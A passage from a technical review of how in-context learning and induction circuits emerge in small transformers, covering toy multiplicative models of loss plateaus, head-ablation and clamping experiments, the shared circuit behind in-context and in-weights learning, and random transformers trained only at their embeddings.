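Pooling the heads makes this a loose test of the race, because heads compete only within their own network, while the pooled correlation also reflects differences between networks. A more direct test would count how often the fastest head in each network was also the first to emerge. On the present evidence, a head's starting weights probably affect its chances of taking the leading role, but they don't determine the whole order in which heads emerge independently of the other heads.

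### Transplanting a trained first layer

A head's speed when trained alone may be a poor guide to its place in the full network, partly because the head has to work with the first layer. When Head 1 trains alone, the first layer can adapt to it. In the full network, the first layer may instead adapt mostly to Head 3, which would favour any other head whose starting weights suit those changes. This explanation is speculative for Head 1, but the transplant experiment shows that the fit between layers can make a large difference.

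In that experiment, a new second layer learned much faster on a frozen, trained first layer when both layers came from the same seed than when they came from different seeds. Singh and colleagues included the experiment in their 2024 paper to explain why they clamp activations rather than weights.

The reason lies in how the layers connect. Suppose a previous-token head copies content v into the residual stream through its output matrix O, and an induction head reads it with its key matrix K. The resulting key is KOv. For any invertible matrix M,

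(KM⁻¹)(MO) = KO

so a first layer that uses MO works just as well for this connection, provided that the second layer uses KM⁻¹. Two networks can perform the same match while storing the copied content in different directions of the stream.

A second layer with random weights is unlikely to read well from arbitrarily chosen directions. If its keys have eight dimensions, as is standard for eight heads in a 64-dimensional stream, each head can read from at most eight dimensions of the stream. A random set of eight captures, on average, an eighth of the squared length of a given vector. A first layer trained alongside the same initial second layer has probably shifted towards directions that this second layer can read, so there is less left to learn.

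The starting weights thus influence how a network implements the circuit, even when they don't affect whether it can learn one. It is unclear how much of the match comes from the first layer's own starting weights and how much from training beside a particular second layer. An experimenter could test this by training a first layer from seed A with a second layer from seed B, then freezing the first layer and attaching an untrained second layer from seed A. If learning was still fast, the first layer's own starting weights would be enough to produce the match. Otherwise, the advantage in the original experiment must have come from the two layers adapting to each other.

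## Why removing heads delays emergence

When Singh and colleagues trained the eight second-layer heads one at a time, every head learned the task, but some took longer than others. Removing three first-layer heads likewise delayed ICL without preventing it. A simple model in Singh and colleagues' 2024 paper helps explain both results. The model multiplies several parts of a circuit together, and each part learns slowly until the others have started to work. Small differences in starting weights can therefore lead to large differences in how long the circuit takes to learn.

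### Three factors and a saddle point

The model has three vectors, a, b and c, which stand for three parts of a circuit. Each has a target, marked with a star, and the loss compares products of their entries:

L = ½ Σᵢⱼₖ (aᵢ\* bⱼ\* cₖ\* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)²

The gradient for one entry of a is

∂L/∂aᵢ = −Σⱼₖ (aᵢ\* bⱼ\* cₖ\* − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ) bⱼ cₖ

The gradient for each of the vectors a, b and c is multiplied by the other two, so each vector hardly changes while the other two are close to zero, however wrong it is. If all three are exactly zero, every gradient is zero and none of them changes.

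Singh and colleagues prove that this point is a saddle, meaning the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. If one entry from each vector moves from zero to a small fraction ε of its target, and the product T of the three targets is not zero, the loss falls by about ε³T². If one of the three entries moves the opposite way, the loss rises by the same amount.

With only two vectors, the same step would lower the loss by about ε²T². For ε = 0.1, the improvement is about 0.01T² with two vectors and 0.001T² with three. With two vectors, the second derivatives of the loss at the saddle can be used to find the downhill direction, but with three they are all zero. The surface around the saddle is therefore flatter with three vectors, and gradient descent takes longer to escape.

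### The waiting time from a small start

Replacing the vectors with single numbers makes it possible to calculate the wait. Suppose the target product is 1 and all three factors start at the same small positive value x₀. They then stay equal, and continuous-time gradient descent gives

dx/dt = x²(1 − x³)

The x² comes from the other two factors, and the bracket is the remaining error. While x is small, the error is close to 1 and the equation is roughly dx/dt = x², with solution x(t) = x₀/(1 − x₀t). This solution grows without bound as t approaches 1/x₀, so leaving the region near zero takes about 10 time units from a start of 0.1 and about 20 from 0.05. In the full equation, x then levels off at 1. Starting from 0.1, x takes 8.1 units to reach 0.5 but only another 1.4 to reach 0.9. This produces a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement, even though the learning rule never changes.

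With two factors, the equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x²). At first x grows exponentially, and it takes about ln(1/x₀) units of time to leave the plateau, which is 2.3 units from x₀ = 0.1 and 3.0 from x₀ = 0.05. Halving the starting value therefore adds only 0.7 units instead of 10. With a single factor, the equation is dx/dt = 1 − x, and there is no plateau because the error shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time.

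If three factors each start at 0.1, their product is 0.001, and if they each start at 0.05, it is 0.000125. Neither circuit would have a noticeable effect in an untrained network, but the one that starts at 0.1 emerges in half the time. A head start can therefore strongly affect when ICL emerges without being a working circuit, and testing the untrained network would not reveal it.

Similar equations have long been used to study deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices together with no nonlinear step between them. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) derives the learning time for two weight matrices. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (2018) gives an equation for any depth, which for three weight matrices is the scalar equation above, written in terms of the product x³. The 2018 paper also describes alignment, which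 the scalar model leaves out. Random weights have to turn towards the right directions as well as grow, and this turning is slower in deeper networks.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends the analysis to fully connected networks with smooth nonlinearities. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the escape time doesn't depend on ε for r = 1, but grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2 and as 1/ε^(r−2) for r ≥ 3. The layers that start at ordinary size change the time only by a constant factor. By this rule, supplying one of three small factors in finished form should cut the wait from about 1/x₀ to about ln(1/x₀), or from 10 units to 2.3 in the example.

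Attention also multiplies its parts together. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) analysed attention without the softmax step, trained on regression from examples in its input. When they merged each head's key and query weights into one matrix, the model behaved like a two-factor network, with an escape time proportional to the logarithm of one over the starting scale. With separate key and query weights of the simplest kind, each head's output was a product of three trained parts (value, key and query), and the heads' outputs were added together. These three parts belong to a single head, whereas those in Singh's model span two layers, so a real induction circuit probably has more than three factors.

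*Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds the same effect in another simplified attention model with small starting weights. The query and key weights stay close to their initial size throughout the first stage of training because the leading term in their gradient vanishes at zero.

The exact times should not be applied to Singh's transformers, which were trained with Adam. Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. This partly compensates for small gradients, so the wait probably depends less steeply on the starting weights than 1/x₀. During the transformer's plateau, the induction circuit's contribution to the right answer is still close to zero, but the network's weights are not at zero, because it has already learned to choose between the two labels in its context.

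### Several heads in parallel

A network with several heads has several chances to build the circuit. The following extension of the scalar model is an illustration and does not come from Singh and colleagues. Each head i has its own three factors, all starting at the same value, and contributes their product xᵢ³. The contributions add up to the output, which should be 1:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ²(1 − Σⱼ xⱼ³)

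Suppose the best head starts at 0.10 and the next at 0.08. The escape takes about 10 time units with both present and about 12.5 without the best head. If the next head starts at 0.01 instead, removing the best head lengthens the escape from about 10 units to about 100. The size of the delay therefore depends on the difference between one over the starting value of the best remaining head and one over that of the removed head.

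The same equation explains why ablating a head in a trained network and retraining without that head can give opposite results. Under this equation, 1/xᵢ falls at the same rate for every head, so the difference in 1/xᵢ between any two heads stays constant. In the first example, the leading head ends at about 0.99 and the other at about 0.29, where it contributes only 2% of the output. Ablating the leading head at this point removes nearly all of the output. But if the weaker head trains alone from the start, it reaches 1 after a slightly longer delay.

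Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, proved a stronger version of this for a one-layer softmax attention model with three heads and very small random initial weights. Each feature of the data ends up concentrated in one head, while the corresponding weights in the other two stay close to their initial size throughout training. The random initial weights determine which head learns a given feature, and each head is equally likely to do so. This closely matches the assignment claim. The heads in this model multiply four trained numbers, which makes the timing more sensitive to the initial weights. In the scalar model with four factors, heads starting at 0.10 and 0.08 would escape after about 50 and 78 units of time, respectively.

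The heads in Singh's transformers contributed more evenly than those in the illustration, so the illustration is more useful for understanding why a replacement takes longer than for judging how much each head contributes in the end.

The toy model also helps estimate the effect of lost capacity. Suppose all eight heads start at 0.1, so none has an advantage, and three of them are missing from the start. The time for the output to reach half its target rises from 8.3 to 8.5 units, which would be difficult to notice. But this assumes that each head has its own copy of all three factors. Suppose instead that the eight heads are in the first layer, where each supplies its own factor aᵢ, and that they share two second-layer factors, b and c. The output is then (Σᵢ aᵢ)bc, and every additional head strengthens the gradient for b and c. Losing three heads now raises the time by half, from 1.8 to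 2.7 units, even though no head started ahead of the others.

The second version is closer to the experiment that removed heads 1, 4 and 7, because those were first-layer heads feeding a shared second layer. It probably exaggerates the effect, because all eight of its heads push in the right direction from the start, whereas random heads would partly cancel out.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that additional heads speed up learning in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They trained transformers on synthetic tasks that require attention to particular earlier positions. Adding heads made learning more efficient, while making each head larger brought diminishing returns beyond a certain size.

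### The three subcircuits

The toy model predicts that if a plateau comes from several parts learning together, clamping some of them in finished form should shorten it, and leaving only one part to learn should remove it. Singh and colleagues tested this on the induction circuit that uses Head 3 in the second layer, and the table gives the results. The paper states the durations in iterations, which must mean training sequences, since a full run has only a million iterations.

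| What the clamp supplies | What the network still has to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | Almost the whole circuit | A similar phase change |
| The finished output of the previous-token head | Matching and copying | A sharper phase change, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
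| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | A short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The finished output of the previous-token head, and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Attention to the correct label | Copying | A smooth exponential |

These runs showed three interacting subcircuits: the previous-token head, query-key matching in the induction head, and copying of the label to the output. Earlier accounts had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy. The main results held across five initialisation seeds.

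The evidence is weakest for the previous-token subcircuit, because no run left it as the only part to learn, so it may contain interacting parts of its own. The clamp that supplies its output also makes the task somewhat easier. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the experimenters calculated the second layer's attention from "A A 0 B A", which puts the previous token's content at each of the middle positions, and then let the layer copy from the original sequence. In a normal network, the residual stream adds the current and previous tokens' content together, and the second layer has to separate them. Some of the speed-up may come from removing the need for this separation.

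A partly formed component also helps the network learn. In another set of runs, the experimenters fixed one second-layer head's attention at various mixtures of the correct and incorrect labels. When the head attended only to the correct label, the loss fell smoothly. As they moved the mixture towards an even split, learning slowed and the usual plateau returned. Surprisingly, the loss also fell smoothly when the head attended only to the wrong label. The network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Whether a fixed head speeds up learning therefore depends on what the rest of the network can learn to do with it.

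Clamping can also slow learning. Fixing previous-token attention in a single first-layer head made little difference, but fixing it in all eight slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying, and that the clamp prevented this.

Other tasks confirm that learning where to attend can account for much of a plateau. In one synthetic task, Baherwani and colleagues biased the attention scores towards the earlier positions that determined each output, and the model learned smoothly and almost instantly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also attributes long plateaus on algorithmic tasks to slow learning of the attention pattern. The paper leaves open why that learning is slow, but multiplied factors are one plausible reason.

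### How classes and labels change the wait

Singh and colleagues next found that increasing either the number of character classes or the number of labels delayed the phase change in the full network. To find the cause, they clamped two subcircuits at a time and measured how quickly the network learned the third.

More classes slowed matching but not copying, which makes sense because telling more characters apart requires a more precise comparison between queries and keys. More labels slowed copying, while matching was as fast as before. Clamping only the previous-token subcircuit let matching and copying develop together. Both changes to the data then caused a delay, and it was no longer possible to see which process each had slowed. These patterns held for most seeds, although some networks learned with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

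The delay from removing a head should therefore depend on the data as well. A first-layer head that helps with copying may be easy to replace when there are five labels but not when there are thousands. The retraining test used far more classes and labels than the 50-character task, so both matching and copying were probably harder. A short delay in one setting doesn't imply a short delay in the other.

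### Reading the outcome of a clamp

The table below covers clamps that remove heads and clamps that supply part of the circuit. Besides lost capacity, another rival explanation is that a clamp changes how the rest of the network trains. For example, every head adds some random output to the residual stream at initialisation, and removing a few heads removes their share of this noise. In networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it, the remaining content becomes relatively larger. A learning rate that suited the full network may also suit the smaller one less well.

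| Outcome | What it supports | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No emergence | The remaining heads could not learn the role | The run ended during a long delay; CIWL formed first; the clamp blocked a function that any replacement would also need |
| Long delay | The removed heads started much closer to the solution than the others | The removed heads also helped another subcircuit; lost capacity; altered optimisation |
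| Short delay | The best remaining heads started almost as close | Lost capacity with no head start; altered optimisation; ordinary variation between runs |
| No change | The removed heads had no advantage, or others were equally well placed | ICL never relied on those heads; another subcircuit caused most of the wait |
| Faster emergence | If the clamp supplied a part, learning that part had caused some of the wait; if it removed heads, they had been interfering | The clamp made the task easier; altered optimisation; ordinary variation between runs |

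Interference is plausible, at least in trained models. Nguyen and colleagues searched three language models for small sets of heads whose removal improves performance on a given task. In SmolLM3, removing at most three heads raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% with no further training. They did not retrain the model without those heads, so we don't know whether it would have learned arithmetic sooner.

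A long delay and no emergence are the hardest outcomes to tell apart. In the parallel-heads example, if the next head starts at 0.01, it takes about 100 time units to succeed, so an experimenter who removed the best head and stopped after 50 would see no emergence. Starting weights with the wrong signs can prolong the wait. If all three factors in the scalar model begin at exactly −0.1, they approach zero but never pass it. If the factors are slightly unequal, one can cross zero, and the product can then grow. In a later four-vector version of the model, Singh and colleagues found that some random starts did not leave the plateau during the simulation.

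A longer training run can show whether removing heads delays in-context learning (ICL) or prevents it, if the data can only be solved by ICL. A longer run on bursty data may not show this, because context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) may form first.

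## Changing the second layer or the data

Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) can prevent in-context learning (ICL) by forming first, but it may also help ICL to form. When Singh and colleagues described ICL's transience in 2023, they suggested lottery tickets in the starting weights as one possible reason why ICL appears at all on data where another strategy eventually replaces it. By 2025, Singh and colleagues instead proposed that a network slowly learning CIWL also builds much of what ICL needs, because the two share a second layer. On this account, ICL appears early because learning CIWL brings the network close to it, not because random networks start near it.

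### One second layer for two strategies

In the training sequence "P 24 Q 37 P", a previous-token head copies information about the first P to the position of 24. The second layer of the induction circuit then matches the final P with that information and copies the label 24. With CIWL, the first-layer heads attend from each label to itself, and Singh and colleagues suspect that these heads turn the label into something like a typical image of its class. If so, the position of 24 would still contain P-like information, but from the weights instead of the context, and the second layer could match the final P and copy 24 in the same way.

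They could not verify this conversion directly, but they have good evidence that the second layer is shared. They combined halves of the network from different points in the normal run, without further training. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of the run, the checkpoints after the initial plateau behaved almost as before, and ICL still rose and fell. When they gave later checkpoints the embeddings and first layer of an earlier one, they behaved like the earlier checkpoint. The switch from ICL to CIWL therefore happened almost entirely in the first layer.

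The finished network also relies on its first layer more than CIWL requires. A one-layer network can learn CIWL, but removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys lowered accuracy on the CIWL evaluator from 98.7% to 57.5%, not far above chance. Removing its contribution to the values lowered accuracy to 59.3%, while removing its contribution to the queries lowered it only to 95.4%. An induction circuit has the same kind of dependence, as one would expect if CIWL had come to use part of that circuit.

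### Transplanting the second layer

If CIWL helps to build the second layer, ICL should be harder to learn on data that CIWL can't solve. Singh and colleagues kept the 12,800 classes but reassigned the labels for every sequence, as in the 50-character task. A newly initialised network stayed at a loss of log 2, which is what guessing gives, for a long time. The same architecture had learned ICL quickly on bursty data, which CIWL can also solve.

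They then took the second layer and output weights from other runs, held them fixed, and trained the rest of each network on the ICL-only data. The output weights turn the network's final vector into a score for each label. Some of the fixed weights came from a CIWL-only run, trained on sequences like those in the CIWL evaluator. Training in that run never rewarded ICL, so any benefit from its weights could not come from an earlier ICL phase.

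| Second layer and output weights | Learning on ICL-only data |
|---|---|
| Random at the start and free to learn | Long plateau |
| From the end of the normal run | Fast |
| From a CIWL-only run, before about 10 million sequences | None |
| From a CIWL-only run, between about 10 and 32 million sequences | ICL emerges |
| From a CIWL-only run, after about 32 million sequences | None |

The successful transplants show that training on CIWL alone can produce a second layer that ICL can use. Singh and colleagues think the later CIWL-only layers had become too specialised. The second layer taken from the end of the normal run still worked, although CIWL dominated by then too, so the earlier period of ICL had probably left it more adaptable.

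It is less clear which part of the transplant helps. The second layer does both matching and copying, and the output weights are also involved in copying. In the experiments on the 50-character task, more labels made copying slower to learn, and here there are 12,800 labels. Both strategies need to copy labels, so much of the benefit could come from copying alone. Transplanting only the second layer's value and output matrices, together with the output weights, would test this.

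How well the layers fit together may also matter, as it did in the transplants of a trained first layer, so a second layer from a different seed might help less. The donor weights came from one normal run and one CIWL-only run, and the useful period could well start and end at different times with other starting weights.

The timing suggests that ICL and CIWL help each other develop. In the normal run, ICL was present after about 3 million sequences, but the CIWL-only run took about 10 million to produce a usable second layer. CIWL is therefore unlikely to have built the layer before ICL began using it. More probably, the two strategies trained it together. Singh and colleagues make a stronger claim in their abstract, that ICL in their setup can only be enabled by the simultaneous development of CIWL. This can't be true of two-layer transformers in general, because they learned ICL without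 CIWL on the 50-character task.

### The four-vector model

Singh and colleagues turned this explanation into a small model by adding a vector to the three-vector model of the induction circuit. Vectors b and c represent the shared second layer. Vector a represents the first-layer behaviour that ICL needs, and d the first-layer behaviour that CIWL needs. Each has a target, marked with a star, and the loss is

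L = (L_ICL + μ) · L_CIWL + α‖a⊗d‖²

where

L_ICL = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

L_CIWL = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²

The symbol ⊗ means the table of all products of the vectors' entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares in that table. Because the two losses are multiplied, learning either strategy mostly solves the task. The constant μ gives CIWL a lasting advantage, since a network that relies on ICL alone still has the term μ · L_CIWL in its loss. The last term penalises having a and d at the same time, because first-layer heads can't attend fully to two places.

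In the main simulation, a, b and c have 20 entries each, d has 160, and μ and α are both 0.1. The longer vector is slower to learn, so ICL has the faster route. Both strategies push b and c towards the same targets, which is the cooperation in the model. The competition shows in the directions in which gradient descent moves the other two vectors:

−∂L/∂a = −L_CIWL · ∂L_ICL/∂a − 2α‖d‖²a

−∂L/∂d = −(L_ICL + μ) · ∂L_CIWL/∂d − 2α‖a‖²d

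Early in training, both losses are high and a grows quickly. Once L_ICL is close to zero, only μ keeps d moving towards its target. As d slowly approaches it, L_CIWL falls, which weakens the gradient that maintains a, while the competition term grows and shrinks a. The loss reaches zero only when a has disappeared and d has reached its target.

A simplified version shows how late the decline comes. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from Singh and colleagues. Suppose that b and c have reached their targets, that a and d are single numbers with targets of 1, and that a adjusts much faster than d. Then a settles at

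a = (1 − d)² / ((1 − d)² + αd²)

With α = 0.1, a is still 0.91 when d is halfway to its target, but it drops to 0.38 at d = 0.8 and 0.11 at d = 0.9. ICL can therefore stay strong through much of CIWL's development and then fade fairly quickly. At d = 1, a settles at zero, which agrees with the finding that ICL does not emerge on bursty data once CIWL has fully formed.

The rise and fall in the full simulation is not strong evidence for the explanation, because Singh and colleagues built in the sharing, the difference in speed and the eventual advantage of CIWL. They had not planned for CIWL to get worse briefly just as ICL is nearly complete, so it is more persuasive that they found a similar small setback when they looked again at the transformer's loss on the CIWL evaluator. In the simulation, ICL lasts when μ = 0, because a network that has learned ICL then gains nothing by learning CIWL.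 This led Singh and colleagues to a new experiment, for which they looked for data on which ICL would be as accurate as CIWL.

### Data and architecture that decide the outcome

Normally, ICL is at a disadvantage because it has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character, whereas CIWL matches it to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by putting an exact copy of the query image in the context. They kept 20 images per class, so CIWL was as hard as before. ICL emerged and did not fade. The table compares this with other changes to the two-layer network or its data.

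| Data or architecture | What happens to ICL |
|---|---|
| 12,800 classes, 20 images each | Emerges, dominates and fades |
| 1,600 classes, 20 images each | Emerges weakly and never dominates |
| 1,600 classes, 5 images each | Does not emerge |
| 12,800 classes, 5 images each, with MLPs added | Emerges, fades and returns |
| Sinusoidal or rotary positions instead of learned position vectors | Does not emerge |
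| Exact copy of the query image in the context | Emerges and lasts |

With fewer classes, CIWL probably forms too quickly for ICL to appear. ICL does not always require learned position vectors. It appeared without them in the small network on the 50-character task, and the 12-layer models in which Singh and colleagues found transient ICL in 2023 used sinusoidal positions on bursty data. Learned positions may matter here because a small network has limited time to form previous-token heads before CIWL takes over.

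*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) introduced bursty training data, and the 2023 experiments with such data showed that the kind of variety in the data matters as well as the amount. With 256,000 images in total, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly when the images were divided into 12,800 classes of 20 than into 1,600 classes of 160. Making some classes moderately more common than others delayed both the peak and the decline. When a few classes dominated the data, ICL never emerged.

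Exact copies also help in larger networks. Singh and colleagues repeated their test with the 12-layer setup and saw no sign of decline in ICL, although ICL fades so slowly in that setup that even the ordinary run had not lost it completely. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on sequences of eight labelled images and a query. On Omniglot, copies of the query made ICL stronger and more stable, and a single copy was enough. On three datasets of more complex images, ICL appeared only with copies.

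Their explanation, unlike that of Singh and colleagues, is that previous-token heads and matching normally hold each other back, but an exact copy makes matching trivial, so the previous-token head can form first. In their attention measurements, this head formed only in the model trained with copies. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) likewise found that repetition within the context speeds up the emergence of ICL, while longer sequences and larger vocabularies delay it. Copies may therefore both speed up the learning of ICL and improve its final accuracy, and the persistence of ICL in the two-layer network doesn't separate these effects.

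Bratulić and colleagues also produced ICL by making memorisation harder. Models trained on 200 Omniglot classes without copies did not learn ICL. They did learn it when the experimenters gave the query's class a random other label in 20% of sequences and changed the label in the context to match, which made memorised labels unreliable but kept the context correct.

### Competition without a shared circuit

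Other accounts of why ICL appears and disappears do not involve cooperation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) treats ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) as largely independent circuits in a race. In its one-layer transformer, an attention head performs ICL while an MLP memorises labels. If the MLP memorises everything first, no error remains for the attention head to learn from, and ICL never forms. The network memorised training sets of up to roughly 10,000 items and learned ICL when there were many more.

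The disagreement with Singh and colleagues may come largely from the task. Nguyen and Reddy join each item and its label into a single token, so the network doesn't need a previous-token head, and there is no two-layer circuit for the strategies to share. In Singh and colleagues' attention-only network, both strategies have to use the same second-layer heads. Musat and colleagues also found ICL and in-weights circuits competing in a two-layer transformer.

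The two groups also got apparently opposite results from regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, ICL faded when they penalised the attention head more heavily than the MLP. In the 2023 experiments, a moderate penalty on all the weights kept ICL from fading during the runs. Penalising the MLPs or the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers did not. Both groups' results fit the rule that ICL lasts longer when the penalty falls on the parts that store memories.

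Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Early in training, the trade-off favours a simple general strategy over a complicated memorised one, even if memorisation would eventually give a lower loss. As evidence accumulates, the lower loss outweighs the complexity. Their model has three fitted parameters and predicts transformers' outputs throughout training on three kinds of task, without using the weights. It probably predicts when ICL will fade better than the four-vector model does. Unlike the shared circuit, however, it does not obviously explain why a network should struggle on data that only ICL can solve, or why a second layer from a CIWL run should help.

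### When the starting weights matter

The experiments on data weaken the idea that typical random transformers start close to ICL. Randomly initialised networks learned ICL quickly, slowly or not at all, depending on whether ICL helped on the training data, how fast memorisation worked and how easily the architecture could attend to the previous token. The training time a random network needs to reach ICL therefore depends on more than its starting weights.

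Data can also steer a network towards ICL from ordinary starting weights. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* trained two-layer networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. Two weak regularities in these sequences push the network towards an induction head before the circuit is useful. One is that a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left, so the first layer can improve the network's predictions by attending to the previous state. When the experimenters removed this regularity in a simplified network, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first. Escaping the plateau therefore doesn't depend on unusually lucky starting weights.

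The starting weights can still decide the outcome when memorisation and an induction head develop at similar speeds. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them, and those trained on more formed an induction head. At 94 chains, some of the 64 model seeds produced an induction head early and others produced none within 50,000 steps. The experimenters could also move this threshold without changing the starting weights. It roughly doubled when they slowed the learning of previous-state attention, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain.

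Nguyen and Reddy found another case in which the starting weights matter. Each of their contexts contains many items labelled +1 or −1. If the labels are drawn at random, a query is slightly more likely to have whichever label is more common in its context. The network learns to use the context's labels because of this small advantage, and it then always reaches ICL unless it finishes memorising first. If each context has exactly equal numbers of the two labels, the advantage disappears, and the starting weights determine whether the network moves towards ICL or towards a worse solution.

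These are small networks on artificial tasks, and the longest-lasting ICL came from data designed to favour it. Natural language has many repeated words and far more to memorise, so ICL may be easier to reach there and slower to fade. The transplants also provide little evidence about what an untrained layer can do, because the useful second layers had all been trained on millions of sequences. The earliest CIWL-only layers, which failed, come closest to testing random weights. But in those runs the output weights were frozen along with the second layer, so the network could not learn a new way to use that layer's output.

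## Random transformers in which only the embeddings are trained

The transplant experiments kept the output weights frozen, but Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained them along with the input embeddings. They froze all the internal layers at their random starting weights, and the networks still learned to look up answers in their context. This is the strongest experimental evidence that ICL is latent at initialisation.

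Zhong and Andreas wanted to know whether transformers are good at tasks like recall because a random transformer is easy to train, even if it does nothing useful, or because it already implements the task in some form. They argue that if new embeddings are enough to produce the behaviour, the random layers must already compute it, up to a choice of encoding. However, the choice of encoding can itself account for much of the behaviour.

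### The recall task and the trained weights

Training changed only the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the output layer. The attention heads, MLPs and layer normalisation kept their initial values. The two-layer model for the recall task, with a residual stream 1,024 dimensions wide, had about 627,000 trainable weights (2.4% of the total) and 25.2 million frozen ones.

Each sequence in the recall task contains one to 30 marker-value pairs, followed by one of the markers again. For "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b", the answer is 2. The pairs are random in every sequence, and fully trained transformers often solve such tasks with induction heads. In this version, the final b is a separate query token with its own vector, so the network has to learn which query token matches which marker. Only the embeddings can store that match.

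The table gives median accuracies over ten random initialisations.

| Trainable weights | Width | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, position embeddings and output layer | 1,024 | 100% |
| Token embeddings, position embeddings and output layer | 16 | 7.5% |
| The whole network | 1,024 | 100% |
| The whole network | 16 | 12.0% |
| Token and position embeddings | 1,024 | 100% |
| Token embeddings and output layer | 1,024 | 98.5% |
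| Output layer | 1,024 | 17.7% |

The wide models succeeded consistently across restarts, so their success didn't depend on a particular set of random weights. The failure at width 16 is weak evidence about the effect of freezing, because fully trained networks of that width failed too. Modular addition, another task in the paper, is a better test of that effect. At width 16, fully trained networks reached 97.2% and frozen ones 1.3%, although both reached 100% at width 1,024.

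The strongest evidence against a ready-made ability comes from training only the output layer. Picking a value from the context at random, without identifying which one followed the marker, would score about 14%, and favouring repeated values would score slightly more. Training the output layer alone did hardly better than this, and no better than a baseline that sums everything before each token, which scored 17.67%. So a random transformer with its original token vectors doesn't produce an answer that a linear readout can recover.

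### How a frozen head can attend to the right token

In one trained model, Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns much like those of an induction circuit, even though the attention heads still had their random weights. A first-layer head attended from each value to the marker before it, and a second-layer head attended from the query to the correct value.

This is possible because a head's attention depends on its input as well as its weights. Leaving out scaling and layer normalisation, the score that a first-layer head gives to position j from position i is

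sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀMxⱼ

where M combines the head's query and key matrices, and x is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. Freezing the head fixes M, but training can still change every x.

A simple construction, which does not come from Zhong and Andreas, can produce previous-token attention with a random M. It starts with random position vectors p and adds a multiple of Mpᵢ₋₁ to each pᵢ. This adds a positive term proportional to ‖Mpᵢ₋₁‖² to the score from position i to position i − 1. The unwanted scores for other positions stay small if random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Two random vectors of width d typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.25 at width 16 and 0.03 at width 1,024. Each head works with fewer dimensions than the full stream, so the real interference is larger, but greater width should still reduce it.

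In this construction, the position vectors encode which positions are neighbours. Almost any random matrix M would work, so M doesn't contain a previous-token head in any interesting sense.

But the network still reached 98.5% accuracy when its position embeddings were left random. None of the trained weights in that version depended on position, so the link between a value and the marker beside it must have come through the random position embeddings and the frozen layers. It is unclear how the network did this. This result is the best evidence in the paper that the random layers do more than hold the information the trained embeddings supply. On ten-digit addition, however, leaving the position embeddings random cut accuracy from 100% to 48.5%, so random ones are not always good enough.

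### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas call their explanation for these results subspace selection. A random network computes many things in different directions of its residual stream. Training the embeddings steers the activity into a small set of directions, a subspace, in which the frozen layers happen to compute the task.

For a random vector v, vᵀMv is as likely to be negative as positive, so a random head has no tendency to attend to copies of the current token. If the embeddings place all the tokens in directions where vᵀMv is positive, the same head will tend to attend to such copies.

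To test the account, they measured how much of the variation in the network's activity lay along its ten most important directions. In the recall task, these directions accounted for 30.0% of the variation after the random transformer's first layer. The ten most variable neurons accounted for only 1.8%, so the computation was not confined to a few neurons, as it might be in a sparse lottery ticket. But in the fully trained network, the top ten directions accounted for 83.5%, so trained transformers can have low-dimensional activity too, and on this task the random transformer's activity was less low-dimensional.

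A second test supports the account better. Zhong and Andreas generated small random transformers as targets, then trained only the embeddings of another random transformer to imitate their outputs. The error rose sharply as the targets' width increased from 12 to 32 dimensions, while fully trained networks imitated the wider targets much better. Random layers seem able to supply only computations that need few dimensions.

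Embedding-only training works less well in deeper random transformers. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, found that it reached 100% accuracy on decimal addition with two layers but only 23.5% with eight. They attribute subspace selection to rank collapse, in which the vectors for different tokens become more alike as they pass through random layers. In a language-modelling test, the covariance between token vectors was about 25 times as high in a 32-layer random transformer as in a two-layer one.

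*Transformers Are Born Biased* attributes untrained models' fixed preferences for certain tokens to a similar contraction. The MLPs' activation functions push the vectors from different sequences towards a shared direction, which depends on the random seed, and attention strengthens the effect by averaging vectors within a sequence. This is good evidence of structure at initialisation, but the structure makes inputs harder to tell apart. Rank collapse is therefore a better explanation for the failure of embedding-only training in deep networks than for its success in networks with two random layers.

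### Memory and language

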